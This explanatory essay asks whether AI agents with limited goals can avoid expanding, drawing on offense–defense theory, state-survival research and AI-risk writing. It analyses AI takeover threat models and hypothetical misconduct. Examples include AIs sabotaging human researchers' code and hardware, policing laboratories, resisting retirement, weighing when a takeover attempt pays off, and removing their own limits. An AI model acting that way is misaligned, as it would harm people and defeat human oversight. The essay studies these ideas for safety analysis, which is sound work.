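# Can AI Agents with Limited Goals Stay Small? The Role of the Offense–Defense Balance

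## Satiable agents, expansionist rivals and the offense–defense balance

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its own over many steps. Some agents may want only a limited amount of resources, but it is an open question whether they could stay within that limit when their rivals always want more. The theory on this question comes partly from research on AI risk and partly from older work by political scientists, who studied why states that are content with what they have so often end up arming, expanding and fighting.

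Suppose one agent's goals need only the output of a single data center, forever, and a neighboring agent wants everything. The first agent has no use for its neighbor's chips, land or power plants, but the neighbor could use the data center. If guarding one building takes few resources however large the neighbor becomes, the first agent can carry on as it is. If guarding it takes more resources as the neighbor grows stronger, the first agent has to acquire more, then guard what it acquires, and eventually behaves much like the neighbor.

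The agent with the data center is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources fully meets its goals and it does not value more for their own sake. Its neighbor is expansionist and always prefers more resources. It may have a goal without a limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, or it may value growth itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, called agents of the second kind "locusts" in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* Locusts want to burn through each galaxy just to reach the next one, whereas a paperclip maker wants galaxies as material. For the satiable agent, staying small means holding a roughly fixed amount of resources while rivals grow, without losing them to conquest or theft and without having to expand.

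### Why limited goals look like an exception

Many researchers expect AI agents to seek resources whatever their goals. Energy, computing power, money and continued operation help with almost any project, so agents with quite different aims should converge on the same means. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that defenders of the idea often conflate: that power would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will in fact pursue power. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent might also pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity, and he finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems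 show that it would pursue that much.

Scruples restrain Thorstad's reluctant bank robber, but limited goals would restrain even an agent that had none. A satiable agent could be entirely ruthless and still stop acquiring resources once it had enough, because it would have no use for more, except to protect what it already had. Extra chips and power plants would not directly advance the data-center agent's goals, but they could support its defenses, and for that purpose instrumental convergence applies to it as much as to any other agent.

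### Satiable and easily satisfied

Let R be the amount of resources that would fully meet an agent's goals. The agent is satiable if such an amount exists, but it is easily satisfied only if R is small compared with what its surroundings offer. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an AI that would be content with a single solar system or a single galaxy. Such an agent is satiable but not small, and the limit on its goals would do little to protect anyone living in that galaxy.

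Satiation also differs from diminishing returns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value each further unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Such an AI may still want the next dollar a little, but it would cooperate in return for much less than an AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its holdings. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI with proportional satisfaction and even odds of a successful takeover would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. A satiable agent that already holds R securely has no reason to gamble, because winning the universe would add nothing to its satisfaction.

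Limited wants may already exist in a modest form. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from an AI safety organization, argues that developers should consider granting an AI's unintended wants when they can easily do so, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. The main candidate is an AI that came out of training wanting high scores, which developers could give it without changing the model they deploy. Some existing models have also shown what may be preferences against being retired, or for continuing to have a voice through a blog. Other wants are difficult or unsafe to grant, such as influence over the model versions that do a company's most important work, or high scores that the AI values as a route to long-term power. The proposal compares the easily granted wants to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but causes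 no trouble as long as there is food.

Whether such an AI would attempt a takeover depends on how much it trusts developers to keep satisfying its wants. On Redwood Research's account, an AI with only easily satisfied wants has no reason to attempt one while its chance of success is below a set fraction, for example 0.99, of its confidence that developers will keep satisfying them. If it is 90 percent confident, the threshold is about 89 percent. If it is 50 percent confident, the threshold falls to about 50 percent. The proposal's author acknowledges its weaknesses. An AI whose motives are 90 percent easily satisfied and 10 percent ambitious may act on the ambition alone once developers satisfy the rest, and AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. It is also unclear what current models want. When the author offered Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic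 model, a choice of rewards in two trials, it mostly denied having preferences of its own, and the money went to charity.

Redwood Research's AI at least has a supplier with an interest in continuing the arrangement. The data-center agent has no developer, court or police force to protect it, so it has to pay for its own security.

### The balance as a cost ratio

The offense–defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, compared with the defender, to reach a given chance of success. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, illustrates it with a country that wants to seize half of a mountainous neighbor. If the invasion costs three times as much as the defense against it, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favor. The defense multiplier, λ (lambda), expresses this balance as the number of units of attack spending that one unit of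 defense spending offsets. A data center facing an attack budget of 300 units needs 100 units of defense if λ = 3 and 600 if λ = ½.

Scholars have other definitions, some broader, but several are close to this one. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, suggests measuring the resource advantage that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. He notes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that attack was easier than usual. His cases are all wars between states, and the rule may not carry over to AI agents. If it does, λ is normally above 1, and a small agent learns little from knowing that it is. The agent needs a λ large enough to make up for the difference in size between itself and its attacker.

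### Jervis's security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the classic account of why the ratio matters. He asks why states may fail to live in peace even when all of them would like to keep things as they are. No authority above them enforces agreements, so each has to protect itself, and many of the steps one state takes for its own protection make others less safe, so they arm too. This is the security dilemma. It hardly arises inside a country, where bars on a window, for example, threaten only burglars. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size threatened any state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever the British intended.

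The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offense–defense balance. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar that the other side spends on forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough, and one side adds $8 million of arms, the other can restore its safety with $4 million. The first then responds with $2 million, and the spending keeps shrinking each round, so the total stays below $16 million. If offsetting a dollar takes a dollar or more, each response is at least as large as the last and the arms race continues. Jervis separately asks whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. When striking first has the advantage, a crisis can lead to war between two sides that both feared it.

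Strong defenses matter most to the weak. Jervis thinks they can allow a small state to hold out against a larger one, or at least make conquest not worthwhile for the attacker. But his claim that aggression can become next to impossible assumes that defense has a large enough advantage and that the states are roughly equal in size. An agent with a single data center is far from equal in size to a neighbor that is taking over a continent.

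Jervis's second variable is whether others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Fortifications are the clearest case, since a state with a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army cannot occupy much of anyone's territory. When the difference is visible, contented states can recognize one another, get a warning when a neighbor starts to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban such weapons. But the difference is often unclear. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range. An aggressor may also want forts to hold one frontier while it attacks across another.

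Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races, reasons to strike first, frequent conquest | A security dilemma, but a milder one; contented states can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; contented states get a warning | "Doubly stable" |

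Jervis writes that in the doubly dangerous world, a state can hardly "maintain its size and influence without trying to increase them". The same problem could keep an AI agent with limited goals from staying small. He knows of no case that fits this world completely, though Europe before the First World War came close, partly because its leaders believed that offense had a large advantage. He thinks most periods of history look more like the world in which offensive and defensive arms are hard to tell apart but defense has the advantage.

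An expansionist neighbor poses a different problem from the security dilemma, in which contented states would stop arming if they could trust each other. Carlsmith's locusts would keep arming even then because they love building weapons, so nobody can negotiate them out of an arms race. A purely defensive posture does not calm such a neighbor, although early warning of its preparations is still useful. The cost ratio between offense and defense matters most against this kind of neighbor. The visible difference between offensive and defensive arms matters more among several satiable agents, which might otherwise mistake each other for expansionists.

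### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that the balance decides whether satiable agents can stay small runs as follows.

1. Some AI agents have limited goals, which an amount of resources R fully meets.
2. Rivals could seize or destroy those resources, and at least some of them would. The agent therefore has a reason to protect whatever meets its goals.
3. Protection takes resources beyond R. These are the agent's defense budget, and the balance sets its size: roughly the rival's attack spending divided by λ.
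4. If λ is high enough, a small, fixed defense budget suffices and the agent stays small. If λ is too low, the budget has to rise with the rival's strength, the added resources need guarding in their turn, and growth has no natural end.

This kind of growth has a precedent. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that about every five years he found a new sphere to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further away from India. Step 4 overlooks a problem with the small, fixed budget. If the rival's attack spending grows without limit, a constant λ only slows the rise of the defense budget. The budget stays fixed only if λ improves as the rival grows or the rival gives up once the data center costs more to take than it is worth.

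Those who think satiable agents can stay small because defense takes few resources accept all four steps and also believe that λ is high enough, or will be once technology matures. Those who think self-defense forces satiable agents to grow accept steps 2 and 3 but reject the claim in step 4 that a small, fixed budget is enough. Some of them expect attack to take too few resources. Others think an agent will keep spending on safety as long as it can get a little more, however favorable the ratio. Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, also doubt step 1, because they think one unlimited preference among many is enough to make an AI insatiable.

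Someone who thinks no single offense–defense balance exists can accept steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3, because the ratio changes with the attacker's aim, the terrain and the pair of opponents, so there is no single λ to divide by. Some critics doubt that anyone can measure the ratio even for one pair. On this view, step 4 also fails, at least as a general rule, because "high enough" has no definite meaning without specifying the attacker and the target.

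## The view that cheap defense lets satiable agents stay small

A small agent can deter its neighbor, even if it would lose a war, by ensuring that the neighbor would spend more resources taking its data center than it would gain. Suppose the neighbor values the data center at 100 units of resources and λ is 3. If the small agent has 40 units of defenses, the neighbor must spend 120 units to take the data center. Even if the neighbor owns a million units, the attack would leave it 20 units poorer, so an agent that always wants more resources has good reason not to attack.

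This argument is stronger than relying on a high λ, which cannot by itself keep the defense budget fixed while a rival grows. If the rival attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost, its total wealth doesn't affect how much defense the small agent needs. The agent needs defenses worth roughly the value of its holdings to an attacker divided by λ, and a satiable agent's holdings don't grow. The agent could also lower that value, for example by rigging its chips to destroy themselves if someone seizes the building.

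The calculation assumes that an attack uses up what the attacker spends on it and that the prize is worth only what it produces. Either assumption could be wrong. A neighbor that finds a flaw in widely used software can use that one discovery against a thousand data centers. A site may also be worth far more for its strategic position than for what it produces, especially if another rival might take it first. And Carlsmith's locusts, which love building weapons, might not count the resources a war consumes as a loss.

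### Attackers at a disadvantage

Much thinking about security assumes that attackers have the advantage. After the 1984 bombing of a Brighton hotel narrowly missed Margaret Thatcher, the IRA told her government that it had "only to be lucky once", while its targets would have to be lucky every time. If most conflicts favor the attacker in this way, each power does best to strike first, and only a ruler strong enough to punish everyone can keep the peace.

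The opposing argument is that many powers can live side by side without such a ruler if attacking is against each one's own interest. That depends on what an attacker stands to gain, how likely it is to get caught, and what it would then lose. Suppose a successful theft is worth 10 units and the others detect and stop one attempt in four. Theft is then worthwhile unless the penalty is above 30 units. If they stop half of all attempts, any penalty above 10 units is enough to deter it. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell used a similar idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), which concerns parties that will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. A protocol can deter such parties by guaranteeing a high enough chance of exposing cheating, even if cheating remains possible.

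Attackers may also be easier to detect than the IRA's remark suggests. Breaking into a computer network usually takes many steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich called this the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009, and added that bigger intrusions are more likely to attract attention. Large operations have tended to need many people, any of whom might expose them, as Edward Snowden did.

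AI weakens parts of this argument. An expansionist agent that runs a thousand copies of itself needs no human accomplices who could leak its plans. A superintelligent one might build factories underground or in space, where rivals cannot watch, then attack with a weapon nobody has seen before and keep backups that survive any retaliation. The argument for stability assumes that the victim or its allies can survive the first strike, identify the attacker, and punish it. A single data center can build its own defenses, but it can do little to punish a neighbor the size of a continent, so it must rely on others for most of that.

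### Defensive acceleration

Some supporters of this view want to shift the balance toward defense. One is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who set out the idea in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls his program d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself, rather than speed up or slow down all technology.

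In Wiblin and Harris's 80,000 Hours interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), Buterin compares mountains and islands with the Mongolian steppe. He thinks people who live behind natural barriers can be free, open-minded and interested in trade, whereas people on the open steppe learn to conquer or be conquered. Technology could give the whole world protection like that of natural barriers. The interview covers four kinds of defense: large-scale physical protection such as better fortifications and resilient communications, protection against disease, cyberdefense, and defense against false information. Such defenses would appeal to a satiable agent because other people's research would raise λ without the agent having to grow.

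Someone has to pay for that research. Buterin accepts that the profit motive will not reliably lead people to develop the right technologies, but Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin leaves open how markets would have to change.

Timing is a harder problem. Suppose an attacker needs twelve months to develop a new weapon. The defender learns of it after six months and needs nine more to build a counter. The defender is then exposed for three months, even if the counter takes few resources to build. Buterin's examples of people fixing the harms of technology include smog and the ozone layer, where they had years to respond. A surprise attack by a superintelligent agent might leave no time to respond.

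Part of his answer is that defenders will have AI too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) criticizes a well-known scenario in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity. The AI's powers increase enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, he objects, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. This criticism is fair, and it applies to any forecast in which only the attacker improves. But it doesn't establish that defenders will keep pace, since a small agent might get the new technology later than its neighbor or be unable to afford much of it.

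By January 2025, Buterin wanted more than better defenses. He wrote in *d/acc: one year later* that superintelligence could be only five years away and, as Bitcoinist quotes him, that "we can't just accelerate the good". He proposed legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI. He also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" that, according to ChainCatcher's 2025 account, could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Such a pause would restrain attackers centrally, which would be unnecessary if defense were reliably cheap.

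Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of Power* raises a further difficulty. According to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he now thinks economies of scale are outpacing the forces that used to hold large powers in check. If a bigger agent gets more out of each chip and power plant, a small one falls behind in output per unit as well as in total output. Buterin proposes forcing technology to spread and letting people build products that work with a dominant company's systems without its permission. On this account, small actors can stay safe only if someone keeps intervening on their behalf.

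### Reasons not to grow

A satiable agent might still build up extra protection just in case, but one reason not to is that growth provokes opposition. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the basic idea of balance-of-power theory is that a rising power's neighbors will naturally see it as a threat. An agent that doubles its holdings to feel safer may find that three neighbors have allied against it, leaving it less safe than before. But the same essay notes that outright military superiority can end the balance altogether. Fear of alarming others therefore discourages gradual growth more than a sudden bid for control that is likely to succeed. This fear also does little to restrain an agent whose neighbors were going to arm anyway.

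Another possible reason comes from Peter Salib, a law professor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard case for humans to fear advanced AI and applies it to an AI that could build a more capable successor. The case has three premises:

- A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
- Almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources.
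- It is hard to make a more capable system share one's goals.

If these are good reasons for humans to worry about a superhuman AI, they are also good reasons for an AI to worry about its successor. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, which then starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If training rewarded the first AI only for paperclips it made itself, a successor with the same kind of goal would also want to make them itself, so it would compete with its creator for metal.

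Sharing a single reward between both systems doesn't solve this either, because a system can come out of training with a goal that was only correlated with the reward. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Likewise, an AI that values bending metal into paperclips could end up with a successor that prefers to cast them, which the first AI would consider a waste of metal.

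Salib also thinks AIs will probably recognize this danger before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can solve the alignment problem, so they would have reason to wait. He thinks they could avoid an arms race among themselves, because there may be only a few of them at first and they might be able to reveal their plans by letting one another inspect their code.

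Most of this does not apply to gathering resources. Buying a second power plant creates no successor whose goals could differ, so Salib's third premise is irrelevant, and his second premise then counts in favor of buying the plant. Salib says that seizing resources would be useful for many goals. He also calls an AI's improvement of its own hardware "relatively limited and low-risk", though he notes that running much faster might still change its priorities.

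The argument does apply when growth requires new minds. An agent that takes over a continent will probably need copies or subordinate AIs to run it, and Salib points out that large organizations often behave in ways that none of their members want. Satiability still reduces some of the danger. Two copies that each want one data center have no need to fight while data centers are plentiful, unlike copies that each want as many paperclips as possible, which are rivals from the start. The remaining risk is that one of the copies turns out not to be satiable.

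Salib's reasoning can also count against staying small. An agent that refuses to improve itself may fall behind a neighbor that does improve, either because the neighbor has solved alignment or because it doesn't understand the risk. The agent's old defenses will protect it less and less. The agent also has a motive to hold others back. Salib suggests AIs might plant bugs in human researchers' code and damage their hardware to stop them from building stronger systems. An agent that did this might keep its holdings fixed, but its neighbors would have good reason to attack it.

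### Small states since 1816

States offer the longest record of small powers living next to large ones. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, even though the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Such deaths almost stopped after 1945. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of which ones did.

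*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. In a statistical analysis that took account of power and alliances, buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia had already divided up Poland this way between 1772 and 1795.

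These findings support the view that small agents can survive, since weakness alone was not fatal. They also expose a gap in the data center calculation. If the data center stands between two expansionist agents, each may be willing to spend 300 units to take it, even though it produces only 100, to keep the other from having it. At λ = 3, the small agent would then need more than 100 units of defenses instead of 40. It may be unable to control whether it becomes a buffer, because that depends on where its neighbors expand.

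Cheap defense less easily explains the sudden drop after 1945. Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced, most clearly when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Nuclear weapons also made great-power war more frightening, and trade gave countries access to one another's resources without invasion. Some small states hardly had to defend their borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep foreign powers out. Zaire could survive with a small defense budget because of the norm, regardless of the value of λ.

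Other researchers doubt that the norm had so large an effect. Using new data, Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had recognized. Aggressors increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, took them quickly, and then tried to avoid a war. His 2026 book *Taking Territory* likewise shows that small, targeted seizures have persisted while large conquests have waned. Altman concludes that the risk of war, rather than respect for borders, restrains states. The chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) finds no fall in state deaths after 1945 among sovereign states in the developing world, even though the norm should have protected them.

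Altman's account fits fairly well with the idea that deterred aggressors take what they can get at little risk and leave the rest. But what they fear is a war that may involve allies and nuclear powers, so the account is little evidence of what a small state can achieve with its own defenses. Small losses are also more serious for a satiable agent that holds exactly what its goals require than for a country that loses an empty island. Losing any part leaves the agent short, so it has to guard everything or keep a reserve.

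### Norms and patrons among AI agents

Small states that survived with outside help are a good precedent for AI agents only if the agents would have similar help. Fazal writes that some states obey the norm against conquest because they have no territorial ambitions, some because they find conquest unthinkable, some because they want a stable world, and some because they fear punishment. Satiable agents could fit any of these descriptions. An expansionist agent has ambitions and may have no scruples, so it would probably obey the norm only if somebody could punish it for conquest.

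The United States was an unusual enforcer. Fazal observes that Woodrow Wilson could more easily oppose conquest because his country had already finished its own, including seizing Native American lands. A small AI agent would similarly want a protector that is very powerful and has stopped expanding. That could be a large satiable agent, such as one content with a solar system, or a human government that still controls the territory where the agent's data center stands. An expansionist protector might help for a while to keep a rival from taking the site, but it would have the same reasons as anyone else to take it later.

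AI agents may have one advantage over states. Poland's neighbors could not credibly promise to leave it alone, but Salib suggests that AIs might inspect one another's code, which could make such promises credible. Each agent would have to understand the other's code, which Salib thinks may be difficult, and know that the other agent actually runs that code.

In a well-governed country, people can go shopping without body armor because the police go after murderers. AI agents under a similar authority could stay small even if attacking took few resources, but their safety would then depend on the authority's strength and goodwill, which may not last. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, warns that the norm against conquest is already breaking down after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and she expects states that border great powers to be in the most danger if nobody enforces it.

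## The view that self-defense forces satiable agents to grow

If nobody enforces a norm against conquest, a small agent has to judge for itself how much protection is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable AI would settle on any amount. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they answer "Probably not" when asked whether an AI could have enough and leave people alone. They describe four ways that limited goals lead to unlimited demands, two of which depend on the offense–defense balance.

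### Wants that never run out

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a set of wants is insatiable if any want in it is insatiable. People want only so much oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people keep an ever-growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. Yet most people would take more wealth if it were easy to get, and many would keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Similarly, an AI might get almost everything it cares about from the output of one nuclear power plant and still have a use for the rest of the universe, because one preference among many remains unfulfilled. The messier its goals, the more likely it is to have such a preference.

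This route does not depend on λ, because an agent with one open-ended want would try to expand even if its other wants were limited and nobody could ever attack it. It also would not have to choose between its own territory and its neighbor's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the neighbor to chimpanzees, which are endangered because humans want land and wood, even though many humans also care about them.

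How much such an agent would risk depends on whether there is a limit to how much satisfaction its remaining wants can give it. Suppose its power plant gives it 99 percent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, and getting the last 1 percent would require a war in which defeat would mean losing everything. The war is then worthwhile only if the agent's chance of winning is above 99 percent. But without a limit, this calculation no longer holds. If the agent values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, a universe of paperclips could outweigh everything the power plant provides, even if the agent cares very little about each one. Redwood Research considers it quite plausible that the unintended motivations of AIs will take few resources to satisfy, which would rule out wants like the one for paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one want to have no limit.

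Doubt about whether it has succeeded can lead an agent to keep using resources, just as an unfulfilled want can. An AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red could finish in an afternoon, but it might then wonder whether its sensors are working. It could build better instruments, check again, and become very slightly more confident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that is never certain of its success would prefer to spend the universe's resources on these tiny gains. This argument doesn't depend on λ either, because the agent would have these doubts even if it had no enemies.

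The gains are small enough that modest dangers can outweigh them. If the agent is 99.9 percent sure that the car is red, all the resources in the universe can add at most 0.1 percentage points to its confidence. If collecting them carries more than a 0.1 percent risk of losing the car, the agent does better to leave them alone. This reply works for resources that somebody else owns or might fight over, but not for an empty asteroid that the agent can mine in complete safety, because then even a tiny gain is a reason to mine it.

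### Something to guard forever

The car also needs protection, since somebody might paint it blue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time would prefer to gather matter and build defenses across the universe, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now.

This argument applies to the data-center agent because it wants the output of its building forever, so its goals are limited in resources but not in time. Suppose its defenses leave a 0.1 percent risk of conquest each century. The agent then has a 99 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a million. An agent with a thousand-year project could reasonably tolerate that risk, as could one that cares much less about the distant future than about the present. But an agent that wants to hold its building forever has a strong reason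 to keep reducing the risk, because any constant risk eventually makes loss nearly certain.

The resources the agent needs for defense depend on λ and on what the aliens want. If the aliens want the data center only for what it produces, the agent only needs defenses that make it unprofitable to take, however large their empire is. If they would attack even at a loss, the agent has to prepare for an opponent whose size it cannot know, and no fixed amount of resources is certain to be enough.

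The other route to growth that depends on the offense–defense balance involves rivals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even an AI whose goals are fully met might see humans as a source of threats, because humans could build a second superintelligence that competes for its resources. This could be true even if the humans had no quarrel with the AI. If an established agent needed few resources to hold off a newcomer, it could ignore what happens in human laboratories. If a newcomer could overpower it within months, the agent would be safest acting before the newcomer exists. That would mean policing every laboratory on Earth, which is a kind of expansion even if the agent acquires no more chips.

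Policing would give others a reason to attack the agent, as would the sabotage that Salib describes. The agent could offer inspections or a treaty instead, but it has little reason to do so unless the others are strong enough to punish it for interfering, and humans facing a superintelligence may not be strong enough.

### Lazy agents and their servants

One possible remedy is to build AIs that are too lazy to take over the world. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a lazy agent is not necessarily easily satisfied, since it may want a great deal but dislike the work. They describe asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. As an agent becomes more capable, it can achieve more with the same effort, so laziness restrains it less.

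A lazy agent might also build a harder-working one to do its job. *Can we just make it lazy?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs that satisfice, meaning they stop once a result is good enough, "aren't a stable equilibrium". Such an AI wouldn't object to creating a mind that never stops, or to removing its own laziness if that took little enough effort.

A small agent would be especially likely to delegate guard duty. Suppose the data-center agent builds a guard whose goal is to make a break-in as unlikely as possible. The agent wants one building, but the guard always has a use for more sensors, more weapons and a wider buffer zone. The agent's holdings would then grow even though its own goals hadn't changed.

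Salib's warning that AIs should fear their own successors applies here, because a guard with unlimited demands could turn on its owner or provoke the neighbors. A careful owner would therefore build a guard with limits. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such limits would last. Developers could, at significant expense, penalize an AI in training whenever it tried harder than a task required, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be a surface patch that fails once the AI is capable enough to cure cancer and modify itself. Their main reason is that "push reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They present this as a recurring lesson of research so far, not a proof. They are also predicting what today's training methods would produce. An AI that understood minds much better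 than its developers did might be able to build a limited guard even if its developers could not.

### Locusts and the strategy-stealing assumption

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether agents with good values can compete with ruthless ones. Paul Christiano gives one reason to think they can in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maker can gather the same resources and fight the same battles. The two need to differ only at the end, when the utilitarian makes happiness instead of paperclips.

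Even if the assumption is true, it offers little to an agent that wants to stay small. It applies to competitors of similar size that keep their share of influence by copying each other's growth, which an agent that declines to grow does not do. In the discussion below his post, Christiano mentions that people who opt out of the competition may leave unaligned AIs with a larger share of influence over the future.

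Locusts are Carlsmith's main example of how the assumption could fail even between equals. If a locust can reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster by burning a whole galaxy, a paperclip maker or a utilitarian can't copy it without giving up a galaxy it needs for something else.

Expansionists that are not locusts can still agree to limit their arms. Suppose two large agents each spend 100 units on weapons, although they would be equally safe if both spent 20. If both make paperclips, a treaty frees 80 units apiece for paperclips. Each still has to check that the other is complying, but both want the treaty to work. If one of them is a locust, the extra 80 units of weapons are part of what it wants, so it gains nothing from the treaty. Carlsmith compares this to playing a cooperation game against a program that defects whatever the other player does.

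However, the arms race he describes would occur only if a little spending were not enough to keep the locusts out. People often assure him that war in space will favor the defender. Their confidence surprises him, so he asks what follows if they are wrong. If they are right, a satiable agent can let the locusts build as many weapons as they like. Among the arguments that self-defense forces growth, this one depends most directly on λ.

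Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he can choose whichever values cause the most trouble. Real competition might never produce a full locust. But he thinks there is pressure in that direction, since an agent that comes to value useful things such as growth for their own sake may gain an advantage. A small agent has some protection even against a true locust, because an agent that wants to grow as fast as possible has reason to bypass a well-defended site while easier targets remain. This protection weakens as the easy targets run out.

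Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing locusts from arising or from becoming strong enough to matter. This also frightens him, because anyone with enough control to do this could impose stagnation or tyranny.

### When is an agent safe enough?

Offensive realism, a theory of international politics, leads to a similar arms race without any locusts. Mearsheimer, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, set it out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), where he argues that only hegemony can guarantee security. As Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, summarizes it, the theory has five assumptions:

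- No authority stands above states.
- Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
- No state can be sure of another's intentions.
- Survival is the main goal of great powers.
- Great powers act rationally.

Mearsheimer concludes that the best way for a state to survive is to be the most powerful one. Great powers that want only safety therefore behave much like conquerors, expanding whenever the benefits outweigh the risks.

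Other theorists accept nearly the same assumptions and reach a different conclusion. Kenneth Waltz, the leading figure in what Mearsheimer calls defensive realism, thought that states seek an appropriate amount of power and then stop. This makes his states satisficers, whereas Mearsheimer's are maximizers. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, traces the disagreement to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers value security very highly. Mearsheimer himself argues that a state can hardly tell how much power is enough, and that the amount it needs may grow, so it is better to achieve hegemony now. His great powers resemble the AI that can never be sure its car is red. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, he thinks even powerful states will seldom believe they have enough power while others still have a lot.

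Slenzok replies that extra security has diminishing returns. People need health for almost everything else they want, but they don't give up everything else to improve it. Each new tank also takes money from other uses, which a fairly secure state will often prefer. Canadians cannot be certain that the United States will never invade, but they know well enough that it won't happen soon. Slenzok concedes that some actors might always prefer a little more security to anything else, but he objects to building a general theory on the assumption that most do.

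This reply works better for states than for satiable agents. A government stops buying tanks partly because it also wants schools. An agent whose goals are already fully met gives up nothing it values when it adds another unit of defense. Diminishing returns alone will not stop it, because even a very small return is better than none. It stops only if getting the extra unit is itself dangerous, or if it doesn't care about risks as small as the one the unit would reduce.

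Trying to become a hegemon has usually been dangerous. Slenzok notes that four of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses failed: those of Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. The United States succeeded in the Western Hemisphere, where its neighbors were exceptionally weak. Expansion alarmed other states, which armed and formed coalitions. According to Snyder, Mearsheimer answers that coalitions are hard to form and some of the losers came close to winning, so their attempts were reasonable gambles.

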